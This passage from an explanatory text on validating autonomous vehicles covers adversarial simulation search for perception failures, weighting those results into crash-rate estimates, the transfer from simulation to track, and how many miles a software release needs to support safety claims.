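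A second program then generates images within that range, varying features such as the obstacle's position and the brightness, and looks for ones the network misclassifies. The last step is to put these errors back into the complete simulation. One miss at 60 m is harmless if the network detects the obstacle in the next image, 2 m later, but a series of misses from 45 m to 25 m causes a crash. Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on a simulated emergency braking system with a deep network for perception, and found misclassified images that made the whole system fail.

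Like the planner-centred scores, this method separates the perception errors that matter from those that don't. It also reveals interactions between perception and braking that neither team would find alone. A developer can respond to each failure by adding training images, changing the braking rule or narrowing the operational design domain.

### From a failure search to a failure rate

A search that looks for trouble finds crashes far more often than they happen on the road, so the proportion of failed tests is not a failure rate. If engineers know how much more often the search creates each situation, they can correct for this. Suppose a program makes other drivers cut in dangerously 10,000 times as often as they really do. If the car crashes in 46 of 1,000 tests, each of those crashes should count as only one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimated rate is then

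46/(1,000 × 10,000) = 4.6 per million.

Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million tests to produce the same 46 crashes.

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) tested such a correction on simulated highway driving. The tested car had 0.046 accidents per test in adversarial traffic, far more than in natural traffic. After weighting, the rates for all five types of accident matched those in natural traffic, within the study's precision. Developers can therefore search for crashes and still estimate how often they happen, but only for behaviour whose natural frequency they know. Weighting also cannot correct for conditions the simulator never produces, such as a flooded road.

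Simulation also has to predict what a real car will do. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated variations of a scene in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a car running Baidu's Apollo software, then repeated a selection of them on a test track with a real car and a dummy pedestrian. A little over 60% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and over 90% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

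This result is useful for deciding which tests to run with an expensive car on a track, but it is much too weak to support a claim about rare failures. If even one in 1,000 simulated successes would have been a failure on the road, a billion simulated successes can't show that the real failure rate is one in a million.

The choice of scenes causes a similar problem. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many of the kinds of crash that kill people now. But the study started from human mistakes, so it couldn't include new kinds of mistake that a person would be unlikely to make, such as pulling over with somebody under the car.

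A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to it, because the program didn't choose its tests at random from real driving. The search may also have passed close to a failure without detecting it. Even a million simulations cover at most 0.01% of the combinations of ten variables with ten values each. Following the safety margin helps when the car gets steadily closer to a crash as conditions change, but if the network recognises a pedestrian perfectly in every coat except one, the margin stays large until the program happens to try that coat.

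### How long a release needs on the road

A developer can use the 3/n rule to calculate how long a single release would have to drive before its own record could support a claim. The table uses Waymo's human benchmarks for injuries and Kalra and Paddock's rate for deaths. It assumes a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week with no failures of the relevant kind.

| Claim about one release | Clean miles needed | Time on the road |
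|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | 0.8 million | under 2 days |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes | 14 million | 3½ weeks |
| Fewer deaths | 275 million | 16 months |
| At most a tenth as many deaths | 2.75 billion | 13 years |

These are minimum times, since a single failure lengthens them. For the most common harms, the fleet can produce convincing evidence within weeks without anyone understanding how the networks interact. A company with 20 cars would need years even for the second row. IIHS's president, David Harkey, warns that the federal reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion", partly because someone has to read and classify the crash reports by hand.

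A fleet of Waymo's size that updates its software about once a month can collect enough data to support the first two claims separately for each release. A claim about deaths requires pooling data across releases and arguing that the latest one is at least as safe as the earlier ones.
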